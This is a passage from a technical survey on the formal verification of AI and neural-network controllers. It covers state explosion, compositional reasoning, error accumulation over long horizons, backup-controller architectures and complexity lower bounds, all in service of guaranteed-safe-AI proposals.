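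Open-loop checks on small networks are now fast, although they can take exponential time in the worst case. A standard benchmark uses 45 five-input networks from an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

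Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, verified closed loops for two simplified collision avoidance systems: a vertical one that tells the pilot to climb or descend, and a horizontal one that tells the pilot to turn. They divided the possible encounters into cells, computed all the advice that the networks might give within each cell, and followed the reachable cells forward second by second. Although the networks had only three inputs and the cells were smaller only where a collision was close, the vertical system needed 653,600 cells and the horizontal one needed 74.1 million.

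Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe under narrow assumptions. In the horizontal system, each aircraft flew at one fixed speed and the other aircraft flew straight. Dividing each speed into 20 ranges would multiply the number of cells by 400, to about 30 billion. When they allowed for position errors of up to 5%, computing the networks' possible advice took about a hundred times as long, and they could no longer verify safety. The networks might keep reversing their advice until the aircraft collided. Better training could prevent this, but smaller cells might not.

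Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop for the original 45 networks. They changed the controller to round the state to a grid before each decision, so a network gives only one answer per cell. Then they worked backwards from every possible collision, using a finer grid whenever the proof failed. They eventually found collisions that also happened without the rounding, even with perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder flying straight. Refinement gave the right result here, because no model could have proved this system safe. Bak and Tran note that the approach works only when the number of inputs is small.

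A camera supplies far more inputs. One network that steers a taxiing aircraft takes an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Even if each pixel were only black or white, there would be $2^{128}$ possible images, or about $3\times10^{38}$, and nobody knows how to define mathematically which of them look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation. The two networks combined have four inputs instead of 128. Using 16,384 cells, they proved that if the aircraft starts on the runway with a fairly small heading error, it stays there and gets close to the centre within 16 seconds. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

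This method could not prove a single state safe for an emergency braking system with larger images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced part of the problem to the grid. After each step, the method counts every cell that the reachable region touches as wholly reachable, and these errors accumulate. In their illustration, it counts nine cells as reachable after two steps, although the true region is smaller than three cells. They reduced the error by treating several steps as one large network, but 3,868 of the 10,000 braking cells remained undecided.

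In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett decided all 10,000 cells in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Simulation found unsafe states in 3,464 cells. Of the other 6,536, forward analysis of the car's motion proved 2,208 safe, and adaptive refinement together with better-tuned bounds added 551. Another 3,774 needed an argument that also worked backwards from collisions, so a different kind of proof contributed much more than refining the forward analysis. The first 80% of cells took about 160 GPU-hours, and the remaining, hardest cells took about 880.

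| System | Variables divided into cells | Cells | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance, 2019 | 3 | 653,600 | 5.54 CPU-hours | Safe under the assumptions |
| Horizontal collision avoidance, 2019 | 3 | 74.1 million | 227 CPU-hours | Safe under the assumptions |
| Braking, greyscale camera, 2024 | 2 | 10,000 | 374 GPU-hours | 2,669 safe, 3,463 unsafe, 3,868 undecided |
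| Braking, greyscale camera, 2026 | 2 | 10,000 | 1,043 GPU-hours | 6,536 safe, 3,464 unsafe |
| Braking, colour camera, 2026 | 2 | 10,000 | 550 GPU-hours so far | 4,677 safe, 3,498 unsafe, 1,825 undecided |

With the colour camera, the controller has 3,073 inputs, but the verifier divides only the car's distance and speed into cells. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the camera with a small world model whose other inputs are physical conditions such as lighting. They estimate that deciding every cell would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Nothing formally relates this world model to a real camera, so the guarantee holds only for the simulated system.

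More accurate controllers can also be harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network but only 10 for a much larger attention-based network, whose distance errors were less than half as large. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the same three researchers call scalability "the central obstacle" and report that the best available verification programs cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous vehicles.

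Better models can tighten bounds without adding cells. For systems with random disturbances, *Beyond Interval MDPs* proves that set-valued models give bounds at least as tight as interval models with the same cells, even if the interval models also limit the probability of reaching groups of cells. Set-valued models also avoid the linear programs that those more detailed interval models require. But the number of cells in a uniform grid still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

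### Symmetry and weak coupling

If components are interchangeable, the verifier can track only how many are in each state. For 65 districts with three possible states each, this reduces about $10^{31}$ joint states to 2,211. Bak and Tran used a geometric symmetry: the advice depends only on the relative positions and headings of the two aircraft, so they could place the intruder at the origin, flying east, in every collision. Symmetry reduces the computation needed, but not necessarily the data. Two districts may follow the same equations even though one has a corroded pipe, which only an inspection of that district would reveal.

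If the parts are weakly coupled, meaning they influence one another only slightly, the verifier can treat each part separately and widen its bound to cover anything the others might do. With every district tested, plan B had a bound of 0.01% per district and 0.65% in total. If the other districts can raise each district's risk by at most 0.001 percentage points, the total becomes 0.715%, still below the 1% threshold. If they can raise it by 0.01 points, the total is 1.3%, and the verifier has to reject the plan or model the interactions.

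### Assume-guarantee composition

Strongly coupled parts can still have separate safety proofs if each proof needs only a simple assumption about the neighbouring parts. Assume-guarantee reasoning proves that each part is safe under its assumption about the others, and that it satisfies what the other proofs assume about it.

Suppose ten tanks stand in a chain and each drains into the next. With 100 water levels per tank, the chain has the $10^{20}$ joint cells from the start of this section. Suppose also that any tank whose inflow is at most 5 litres a second never overflows and releases at most 5 litres a second. If a valve limits the first tank's inflow to 5 litres a second, no tank in the chain overflows. The verifier can check each tank separately, which takes 100 cells per tank, or 1,000 in total.

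The same reasoning works if the last tank feeds back into the first, provided that the guarantee for each tank at the next moment depends only on how the other tanks have behaved up to now. This condition avoids circularity because the proof can proceed step by step from a safe start.

Composition also makes minimization more useful. In *Formula-Dependent Equivalence for Compositional CTL Model Checking*, Aziz, Shiple and colleagues shrink each component before combining it with the others, keeping only the distinctions that matter for the property being checked. *Sigref*, which presents tools for bisimulation minimization, describes the benefits as particularly impressive for systems built by composition.

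### A shared generator

This decomposition can fail when components share a resource. Suppose each of ten tanks has a pump that has to run 10% of the time, and the tank is safe as long as the pump has power at those times. All ten pumps depend on one generator, which can power only five at a time. Harm occurs if six or more have to run together, and the specification allows this at most 1% of the time.

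If the pumps' needs are independent, six or more have to run at once about 0.015% of the time. If heavy rain fills all the tanks together, all ten pumps have to run at once 10% of the time, even though each tank examined alone looks the same as in the independent case.

A sound verifier that uses only the figures for individual tanks has to allow for an even worse case, in which the pumps always run in groups of six. On average, one pump has to run at any given time. If six or more have to run together for a fraction $p$ of the time, this average is at least $6p$, so $p$ is at most $1/6$. Running in groups of six reaches that limit, so the best possible bound is 16.7%, even with perfect data on every individual tank.

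The missing fact is about the tanks together, but finding it need not require a model of all their joint states. A record of the generator's load would show how often six or more pumps run at once. The number of pumps running has only 11 possible values, compared with 1,024 combinations of individual pumps. Alternatively, the engineers could install a generator that can run all ten pumps at once, which would make each tank's assumption true whatever the others do. Local refinement works again after either change, provided somebody has noticed that the tanks share a generator.

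### The exchange over coarse-graining

In an online discussion of an earlier plan for guaranteed safety, a critic doubted that checking such a world model was feasible even in principle, because there would be too many states and actions. The critic argued that a verifier would either run out of computing time and miss some of them, or merge them into a coarser model and depend on how well it merged them. The critic suspected that the hard part would be finding a good enough way to describe the world at several levels of detail.

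David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agreed with much of this. Dalrymple expected AI systems to learn most of the coarse-graining and accepted that tighter bounds take more computing time. But sound bounds on probabilities are always available in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. If the bounds are too loose to justify trusting a policy, nobody releases the policy, and the plan is useless but not dangerous.

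Dalrymple is right about soundness, because a sound coarse model still includes every state after merging them. Running out of time therefore won't make the verifier approve something dangerous, as long as the detailed model is correct. The verifier could still approve almost nothing, and the lower bound of Chow and Tsitsiklis makes that a serious possibility for models with many variables and no helpful structure.

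Dalrymple did not expect existing methods to scale well either. Dalrymple proposed building world models from parts and having AI systems search for certificates that combine several kinds of argument, instead of relying on one large partition into cells. Dalrymple agreed that the modeling framework was the hard part and recommended working on it first.

Some certificates avoid the explosion. The function $V$ for the Lorenz system covers infinitely many states without any cells. A quadratic function of ten variables has only 66 coefficients, compared with $10^{20}$ cells. However, a safe system may not have such a function. *Beyond Interval MDPs* also notes that, for systems with random disturbances, methods based on such certificates give looser bounds than cell-based methods and often work only for a limited number of steps.

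## Long horizons

Many harms develop over more steps than a proof can easily cover. A model that is almost exact for one step can be useless for a thousand, because each step adds error and later predictions build on earlier ones. Uncertainty can therefore accumulate over a long horizon even in a system with few parts.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose each step of a process costs between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\alpha$ applies to later costs, as in the theorem of Chow and Tsitsiklis. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\alpha)$ steps, is also the largest possible total cost. Suppose too that a model of the process is slightly wrong. In any state, it puts up to a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states, and it misjudges the cost of the step by up to $\eta$. The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh,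 limits the gap between a policy's true expected cost $V$ and the cost $\hat V$ computed from the model:

$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{\eta}{1-\alpha}+\frac{\alpha\,\delta}{(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

To prove the lemma, let $D$ be the largest gap from any starting state. The first step contributes at most $\eta$. With probability up to $\delta$, the model and reality then move to different states, whose future costs differ by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. Otherwise they move to the same state, where the gap is again at most $D$. Future costs count $\alpha$ times as much, so $D\le\eta+\alpha\delta/(1-\alpha)+\alpha D$, and solving for $D$ gives the bound.

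The effective horizon appears squared because the model can go wrong at any of about $1/(1-\alpha)$ steps, and each mistake can change the cost of about that many later steps. Over $H$ steps without discounting, the bound is $\eta H+\delta H(H-1)/2$.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the lemma greatly overstates the error at long horizons. It adds $\delta$ again at every step, even after the model and reality have already parted, and so eventually misplaces more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the share of probability on which the two still agree, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives

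$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}-\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta$ at 0.1% and exact costs, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Effective horizon, and largest possible cost | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

The second bound is the tightest possible using $\delta$ and $\eta$ alone. For example, if a pump actually runs forever at a cost of 1 per step, but the model gives it a 0.1% chance per step of switching off permanently, the error equals the bound.

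Risk bounds grow more slowly with the horizon than the lemma's bound, because a probability of harm cannot exceed 1 however long the effects of the harm last. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the true and modeled distributions over states differ by at most $\min\{1,H\delta\}$ after $H$ steps. This bound grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically, but it eventually reaches 1, where it is vacuous.

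### How risk bounds accumulate

If the probability of harm is at most 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps, adding the bounds gives an upper bound of 100% on the probability of harm over the whole run. A lower bound of $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, is valid if the steps are independent or, more generally, if the 0.1% limit holds at every step whatever happened before. If the limit holds only on average over what happened before, failures at different steps might never occur in the same run, and harm could be certain.

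Under a 1% threshold, a plan with this risk per step can run for only ten steps. To run for 1,000, it would need a bound of about 0.001% per step.

If an interval model puts the probability of harm at each step between 0 and 0.1%, the probability of any harm ranges from 0 to 63% over 1,000 steps and from 0 to 99.3% over 5,000. Refining only the early steps barely lowers the upper bound. If engineers proved the first 100 of 1,000 steps perfectly safe, the bound would still be 59%. They would have to prove 990 steps safe to get it below 1%, so $\rho$ would be 0.99. This is the same problem as in plan B, with steps in place of districts.

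However, many steps may rely on the same part. If all the risk comes from one valve, a test that lowers the limit on its risk to 0.0005% per step brings the total for 1,000 steps down to 0.5%. A single refinement is then enough because the uncertainty, though spread over time, is localized in the model.

A poor choice of model can also make the total risk look worse than it is. Suppose a machine has a 0.1% chance of containing a hidden defect that will eventually cause harm, and is otherwise safe. The total risk is at most 0.1% over any horizon. A verifier that adds a new 0.1% risk at every step will compute 63% over a thousand steps, because it counts one uncertainty a thousand times. Including the defect in the model's starting state fixes this. Plans in which each step encounters something new remain difficult.

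Over an infinite horizon, even a tiny error can invalidate a safety proof. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) takes a system that can stay in its safe set forever and adds a small chance, at every step, of a jump that may land outside. However small that chance is, the system eventually leaves, so the probability of permanent safety falls from 1 to 0. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) reports that over finite periods the error generally grows only linearly with time, both for certificates called barrier functions and for some common methods that divide the state space into cells.

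### The sparse-sampling trade-off

Working backwards from the horizon takes computation proportional to the number of steps, but it has to cover every state. A local alternative starts from the current state and explores only what might happen next. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) proves that this can find a nearly optimal action with an amount of computation that does not depend on the number of states.

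Their algorithm needs only a simulator. For each of $k$ possible actions, it draws $C$ random next states, and then does the same from each of those states, down to a depth of $H$ steps. It then works back up the tree, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the best action. $C$ need not grow with the number of states, even if there are infinitely many, because a small sample is enough to estimate an average even if it represents the possible next states poorly.

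This requires a tree of about $(kC)^H$ nodes. With two actions ($k = 2$) and ten samples for each ($C = 10$), looking five steps ahead ($H = 5$) takes 3.2 million simulator calls, and ten steps takes about ten trillion. Fifteen steps would take about 1,000 years on a computer that makes a billion calls a second. The proven guarantee requires a far larger tree. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 10% of the largest possible value, the theorem's formulas give roughly $10^{870}$ nodes.

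Kearns and colleagues also proved that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Suppose each of $H$ steps offers two choices, each leading to a new state, and only one of the $2^H$ final states has a reward. A planner that knows the process only through a simulator has to find that state by trial, which takes on the order of $2^H$ calls. The same argument applies to a verifier looking for the one sequence of choices that leads to a disaster. Local search avoids work that grows with the number of states, but the number of futures it has to search can grow exponentially with $H$.

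A verifier can check one fixed policy in a simulator with known probabilities by simulating complete runs, without searching the tree of possible futures. If 299 runs end without harm, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk of harm is below 1%, however long each run is. But if the model includes Knightian uncertainty, the verifier has to look for the worst case the model allows at every step, which means searching the tree.

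The exponential growth also stops if different paths lead to the same states. Kearns and colleagues point out that merging repeated states keeps the tree narrow when the system can reach only a few states. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) extends the idea to continuous states. Its planner draws one set of possible states for each future step and evaluates every candidate action against that set, so the samples do not multiply. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman proved that the computation then grows only as a power of the horizon, provided that the shared samples adequately cover the states each action might lead to and that values change smoothly enough. This does not help with the single-reward tree, where every choice leads to a different state.

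### Systems that forget, and invariants

Errors need not build up if the system itself removes them. Suppose a model makes a new error of up to $\epsilon$ at each step, and the system multiplies existing errors by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the total error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1}).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the total error the rough form $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$ for $L$ above 1, where errors grow exponentially, as in chaotic systems. If $L$ is below 1, the system is a contraction, and the total error never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-L)$. For example, an unheated room might lose a tenth of its temperature difference from the outside air every hour. A model that adds up to 0.1 degrees of error each hour is then never off by more than 1 degree. If the room kept all its heat, the error could reach 10 degrees after 100 hours.

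*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns in tests of learned models on simple simulated systems. One model, which computes each state only from the one before, made errors that grew exponentially as it predicted further ahead. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell at longer horizons, probably because the object came to rest.

The effect of past states can also fade in noisy systems, a property called mixing, but this does not stop risk from accumulating. A machine that returns to the same condition every night may still have a 0.1% chance of injuring someone every day. Contraction and mixing help with specifications about the state at a given time or the long-run frequency of an event, but much less with a requirement that something never happen.

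The best remedy for long horizons is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no step can break. Suppose a payment program refuses any payment larger than the account's balance. A verifier can check that no single payment makes the balance negative. A balance that starts at or above zero therefore stays at or above zero after any number of payments, and the verifier never has to predict who will pay whom.

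An absorbing set is a region that a system never leaves once inside. According to a theorem in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), if a random system has continuous states and a closed and bounded safe set, its probability of staying in that set forever is zero from every starting state exactly when the set contains no absorbing set. Over a finite horizon, a region that the system almost never leaves may be enough. If a hardware fault can break the payment rule with a probability of one in a billion per payment, the total risk reaches 1% after about ten million payments.

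### Prediction error in learned world models

Engineers can't write every world model by hand, so the behaviour of learned ones matters. Many recent models read a text description of a situation and an action, then predict what text the environment will return. To look ten steps ahead, researchers usually feed each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) compares this method with a model that lists the changes from all ten actions in a single pass, which ordinary code then applies. The paper tests both in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, and CEO-Bench, a simulated company, and scores their predictions out of 100.

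| Method | ScienceWorld, 1 step | ScienceWorld, 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 step | CEO-Bench, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, from the full history | 94.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Step by step, from a summary of the state | 93.3 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 72.2 |
| Single pass | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.2, without special training | 82.1 | 68.2 | 92.7 | 69.5 |

A good one-step score is weak evidence of a good model. On CEO-Bench, simply repeating the company's last known figures scored 90.1 at one step and 59.2 at ten. Wang and colleagues also added a false loss of $5,000 a week to the starting summary. This lowered the step-by-step model's score by 8 to 14 points at every horizon, but the single-pass model's by only 1.7 points on average. Better design can slow the accumulation of errors considerably, though *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no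 existing remedy eliminates it.

Some models drift more slowly. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that the share of predictions passing a check on the state fell from 96.8% in the first five steps to 91.7% beyond step 25 for one kind of model, and from 96.1% to 89.4% for another. Even the best of these figures means that 3.2% of predictions failed the check, well above a 1% threshold, and an average score does not give a sound bound on the failure rate.

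The type of environment makes a large difference. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) let AI agents complete tasks inside a learned model, then replayed their actions in the real environment. In three environments with fixed rules, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. In an online shop with varied search results, the figure was 67%. Local refinement had a clear success there, as starting the model from real search results raised one agent's figure from 56% to nearly 100%, so most of that agent's drift came from one identifiable part of the model.

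Li and colleagues also found that predictions were less reliable for weaker agents, whose actions differed more from those in the training data. A verifier would face the same problem with a new AI system that proposes unfamiliar actions. The simulation lemma assumes a limit on the model's error in every state, which a low average error on past data does not guarantee.

### Guaranteeing only short periods

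Advocates of guaranteed safe AI respond to these problems by proposing guarantees that cover only a short period at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it must shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes a new check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that nobody yet knows how long the guaranteed periods can be, but argues that even fairly short ones would be very useful. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but they leave less time to verify the next policy.

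Each new check can start from new measurements, which removes the prediction error that built up during the last period. It can also account for changes in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety estimate based on data from earlier driving.

Renewing an approval does not cancel the risk from earlier periods, however. If a verifier approves a system every day with a 1% risk threshold, the bound on the risk for a year is about 97%. To keep the year's risk below 1%, the daily threshold must be about 0.0027%.

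The black-box simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, with a simple backup. Engineers first prove that the backup can keep the system safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states, called the recoverable states. While the advanced controller is running, the verifier only checks that the system will still be in a recoverable state over the next couple of steps. If the verifier can't confirm this, the backup takes over before the system leaves the recoverable states.

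For example, a car that travels at up to 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs up to 40 metres to stop. The backup brakes the car. If the verifier checks twice a second, the car can travel another 10 metres before the next check. The verifier can therefore leave the advanced controller in charge as long as the next 50 metres of road are clear and nothing can enter them. It doesn't need a model of the controller's plans or of the road beyond those 50 metres.

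Recoverability becomes an invariant because every approved step ends in a state from which the backup works. The guarantee can therefore last indefinitely, even though each check covers only a short period. A long-horizon proof is still needed, but only for the backup, which engineers can choose for its simplicity.

### Slow, cumulative and irreversible harm

The car has a good backup because stopping makes it safe within seconds. Some harms develop too slowly for a backup to be checked over such a short period. Suppose an AI system manages the pumping of groundwater, and the backup is to stop pumping. No single day's pumping does noticeable damage, but after some years the ground may compact and permanently lose part of its capacity to hold water. It may also continue to sink for some time after pumping stops. To check whether today's state is recoverable, the verifier still has to predict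 what will happen to the ground over years.

If engineers know which quantity accumulates, they can often handle the accumulation by including that quantity in the state. For example, they can use a meter to enforce the invariant that the total amount pumped stays under a limit set well below any level that could cause damage. This requires knowing a safe limit, but not predicting each day's demand.

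A backup can also disappear gradually. A company that lets an AI system do its accounts could return to human accountants after a month, but after five years the accountants may have left and nobody may understand the records. Every monthly renewal could look safe if the verifier assumed that the original backup still existed.

A backup controller cannot undo an irreversible action, such as publishing a password. Deploying the AI system only briefly does not shorten the consequences either. Even a one-second action may need a guarantee that covers decades, because the definition of guaranteed safe AI in Dalrymple and colleagues requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, including those that come after the system has stopped.

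AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose such a task takes 2,000 steps. If the risk at each step is bounded by 0.1%, adding the bounds gives 200%, which is vacuous. But if the agent works on an isolated copy of the files, the backup is to delete the copy, so most steps are recoverable. Isolation thus limits the risk to the steps that affect anything outside the copy, such as sending a message or making a payment. If there are only five of these, a bound of 0.1% on each gives a total of 0.5%.

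Li and colleagues tried a simple version of this in their online shop, where a purchase ends the task. Before buying, an agent used the learned model to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and kept shopping if the model predicted failure. With up to four checks, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, rose from 61% to 65%. With up to 50 checks, it was only 62%, perhaps because repeated checking led the agent into situations that the model predicted less well. The improvement is useful, but the learned model gives no sound bound on the chance of a bad purchase.

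Isolation works less well when the harm comes from the finished product. An agent may introduce a flaw at step 40 that does nothing until a customer uses the program a year later. Deleting the copy removes the flaw only if someone finds it before release, so the check at release has to cover everything the program might do for as long as people use it. A proof can cover all of this if the specification is an invariant of the code, such as the rule about account balances. If the specification concerns what people will do with the program, the verifier needs a model of those people over the same period.

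## Hardness results for verification

A proof about a program can cover every future use of it, but such proofs can be extremely hard to find, and some safe programs have none. Many of the lower bounds in earlier sections came from missing information. Other limits apply even when the verifier has a complete description of the system, because the verifier's computation may take too long or never end.

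### Undecidable questions

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is undecidable. Questions about harm are undecidable for the same reason. If we add a harmful instruction to the end of any program that does no harm while it runs, the new program is harmful exactly if the original one stops, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

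It follows that in any reliable proof system, some harmless programs have no proof of harmlessness. If every harmless program had one, a computer could decide whether a program is harmless by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Either the program would eventually do harm or the search would find a proof.

These theorems rule out a verifier that always answers yes or no correctly, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know", which a gatekeeper can treat as a refusal. Such verifiers are in regular use. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th edition of a competition between them.

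Verification can also be undecidable for models of physical systems. A hybrid automaton combines continuous change with discrete switches, like a thermostat that turns a heater on or off as the temperature drifts. Whether such a system can reach a harmful state is undecidable in general, because a few tanks and valves can act as a computer. A tank can store the number $c$ as a water level of $2^{-c}$ metres, so that halving the level adds one to the number and doubling it subtracts one. Two such numbers and suitable switching rules are enough to run any program, so deciding whether a certain valve ever opens amounts to solving the halting problem. Reachability is decidable for some simpler automata, such as those whose only continuous quantities are clocks that run at the same speed.

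The tank computer depends on perfect precision. By the time a tank stores the number 34, its water is shallower than the width of an atom. Suppose instead that a disturbance can shift each variable by up to $\varepsilon$ before and after every step, and divide the range of the variables into cells of width $\varepsilon$. Merging the states in each cell adds only behavior that the disturbance could also cause. So if the coarse model is safe, the real system is too, and if the coarse model is unsafe, the disturbed system can reach harm. As long as the variables stay within a bounded range and a program can compute which cells lead to which, the check always finishes with a correct answer, either "safe" or "unsafe under disturbances of size $\varepsilon$". It rejects a safe system at every $\varepsilon$ only if arbitrarily small disturbances would make that system unsafe, and engineers have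 little reason to approve such a system.

Robust versions of undecidable questions can therefore be decidable, but this proof decides them by global modeling. With $n$ variables between 0 and 1, it needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ cells. Local refinement may need fewer, but the proof does not guarantee it.

### Finite systems with short descriptions

A computer can in principle determine whether a finite system can reach a harmful state by visiting all of the system's states. But if the system is described by a short program instead of a list of states, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's size, however long the computation takes. This is because a computer with 1,000 bits of memory is itself a finite system with a short description, and a harmful state can be defined as one in which it prints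 a particular answer. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved a related result that needs no unproved assumption. They call a verifier accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may answer "don't know". Consider a program that runs the verifier to check whether the program itself will stop within $T$ steps, for some fixed $T$. The program stops at once if the verifier answers no, and runs forever otherwise.

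Suppose an accurate verifier is asked whether the program stops within $T$ steps. If it answered "no" with time to spare, the program would stop within the limit, and if it answered "yes", the program would never stop. Either answer would be wrong, so the verifier must use almost all of the $T$ steps or answer "don't know". Unless it answers "don't know", it does about as much work as visiting $T$ states. Yet anyone who trusts the verifier to be accurate can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop in time. This result holds for every accurate verifier, but only on a program designed to defeat that particular verifier.

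### The enumeration lower bound for neural networks

Many controllers and learned world models are neural networks, and researchers have studied verification most closely for networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Exact verification means determining whether a network's output stays at or below a threshold for every allowed input. This problem is coNP-complete. It is in the class coNP because whenever the answer is "no", an input whose output exceeds the threshold is a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is complete because a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every other problem in coNP.

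The exhaustive method relies on a ReLU network being piecewise linear. Each neuron in the first layer switches on at a flat boundary, and together these boundaries cut the input space into regions, which later layers divide further. Within each region the same neurons are on, so the output is linear and linear programming can find its maximum quickly. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions for two inputs, about 79 million for five and about 19 trillion for ten.

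Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that for $d$ inputs and $\ell-1$ hidden layers of up to $n$ neurons each, this method takes about

$$n^{(\ell-1)d}$$

steps, multiplied by a power of the length of the network's description. They also prove that it is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" all at once by making each letter true or false. It states that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of letters.

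The proof turns a different problem into a network. For example, the problem might be to choose one person from each of three teams of two so that all three get along. The members of the first team are numbered 1 and 2, the second 4 and 8, and the third 13 and 21. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so each sum identifies one pair. The network has one input per team. Each input contributes up to one point to the output if it is close to the number of someone in that team, and each pair of inputs contributes up to one point if its sum is close to the sum for two people who get along. The highest possible output is 6 if a compatible trio exists and at most 5 if not.

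A verifier that can decide whether the output ever exceeds 5 can therefore solve the organiser's problem. The network needs only three neurons for each person and for each compatible pair, and it has one input per team. Earlier work showed that, under the hypothesis, the running time for the organiser's problem has an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of teams. The exponent for verification must therefore grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even with a single hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove a similar bound for depth, in which the exponent must grow with the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. Approximating the maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

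This is the closest formal result to the claim that no targeted method always beats the exhaustive one. The bound applies to counterexample-guided refinement, branch and bound, and any future method. But "essentially optimal" fixes the exponent only up to a constant factor, so a method that took $n^{d/10}$ steps would not contradict the theorem. For 100 neurons and 20 inputs, that is $10^4$ steps instead of $10^{40}$. The theorem shows that, on the hardest networks, the number of steps in local refinement must also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. It does not show that the ratio $\rho$ stays close to 1, or even that it cannot fall towards zero.

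One exception is deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs. A method in earlier work by Froese and others does this in $(d+1)^d$ steps times a fixed power of $n$. The first factor grows with the number of inputs, $d$, but not with the size of the network, and with five inputs it is only 7,776.

### Random noise in the weights

The hard networks in such proofs have carefully chosen weights, and real weights are never so exact. Smoothed analysis accounts for this by adding random noise to every number in a worst-case problem and averaging a method's running time over the noise. It helped explain why the simplex method, a standard technique for linear programming, is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

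*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies neural networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, after noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 is added to every weight. It proves that no exact verifier has an average running time polynomial in the network's size for every original network. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, which roughly means that randomized algorithms cannot quickly solve problems such as 3-SAT.

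Soltanalian starts from a list of $m$ conditions in 3-SAT and builds a network with four neurons per condition. The network's highest output is one third of the number of conditions that can hold at once. By an earlier theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists whose conditions can all hold from lists where at most 90% can. The highest output is $m/3$ for the first kind of list and at most $0.3m$ for the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of $m/60$ on each side. The noise moves the output by less than $0.01m$ on average, and the probability that it changes the answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is below 0.04% for 64 conditions or more.

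The hard networks withstand the noise because their margin is spread across the whole network and grows with the network's size. Soltanalian compared two networks, each made of 128 similar blocks. When every block contributed to the margin, he could guarantee an unchanged answer in half the trials at a noise level of about 0.0011. When only one block contributed, that level fell to about 0.0000085 because noise in the other 127 blocks masked the difference.

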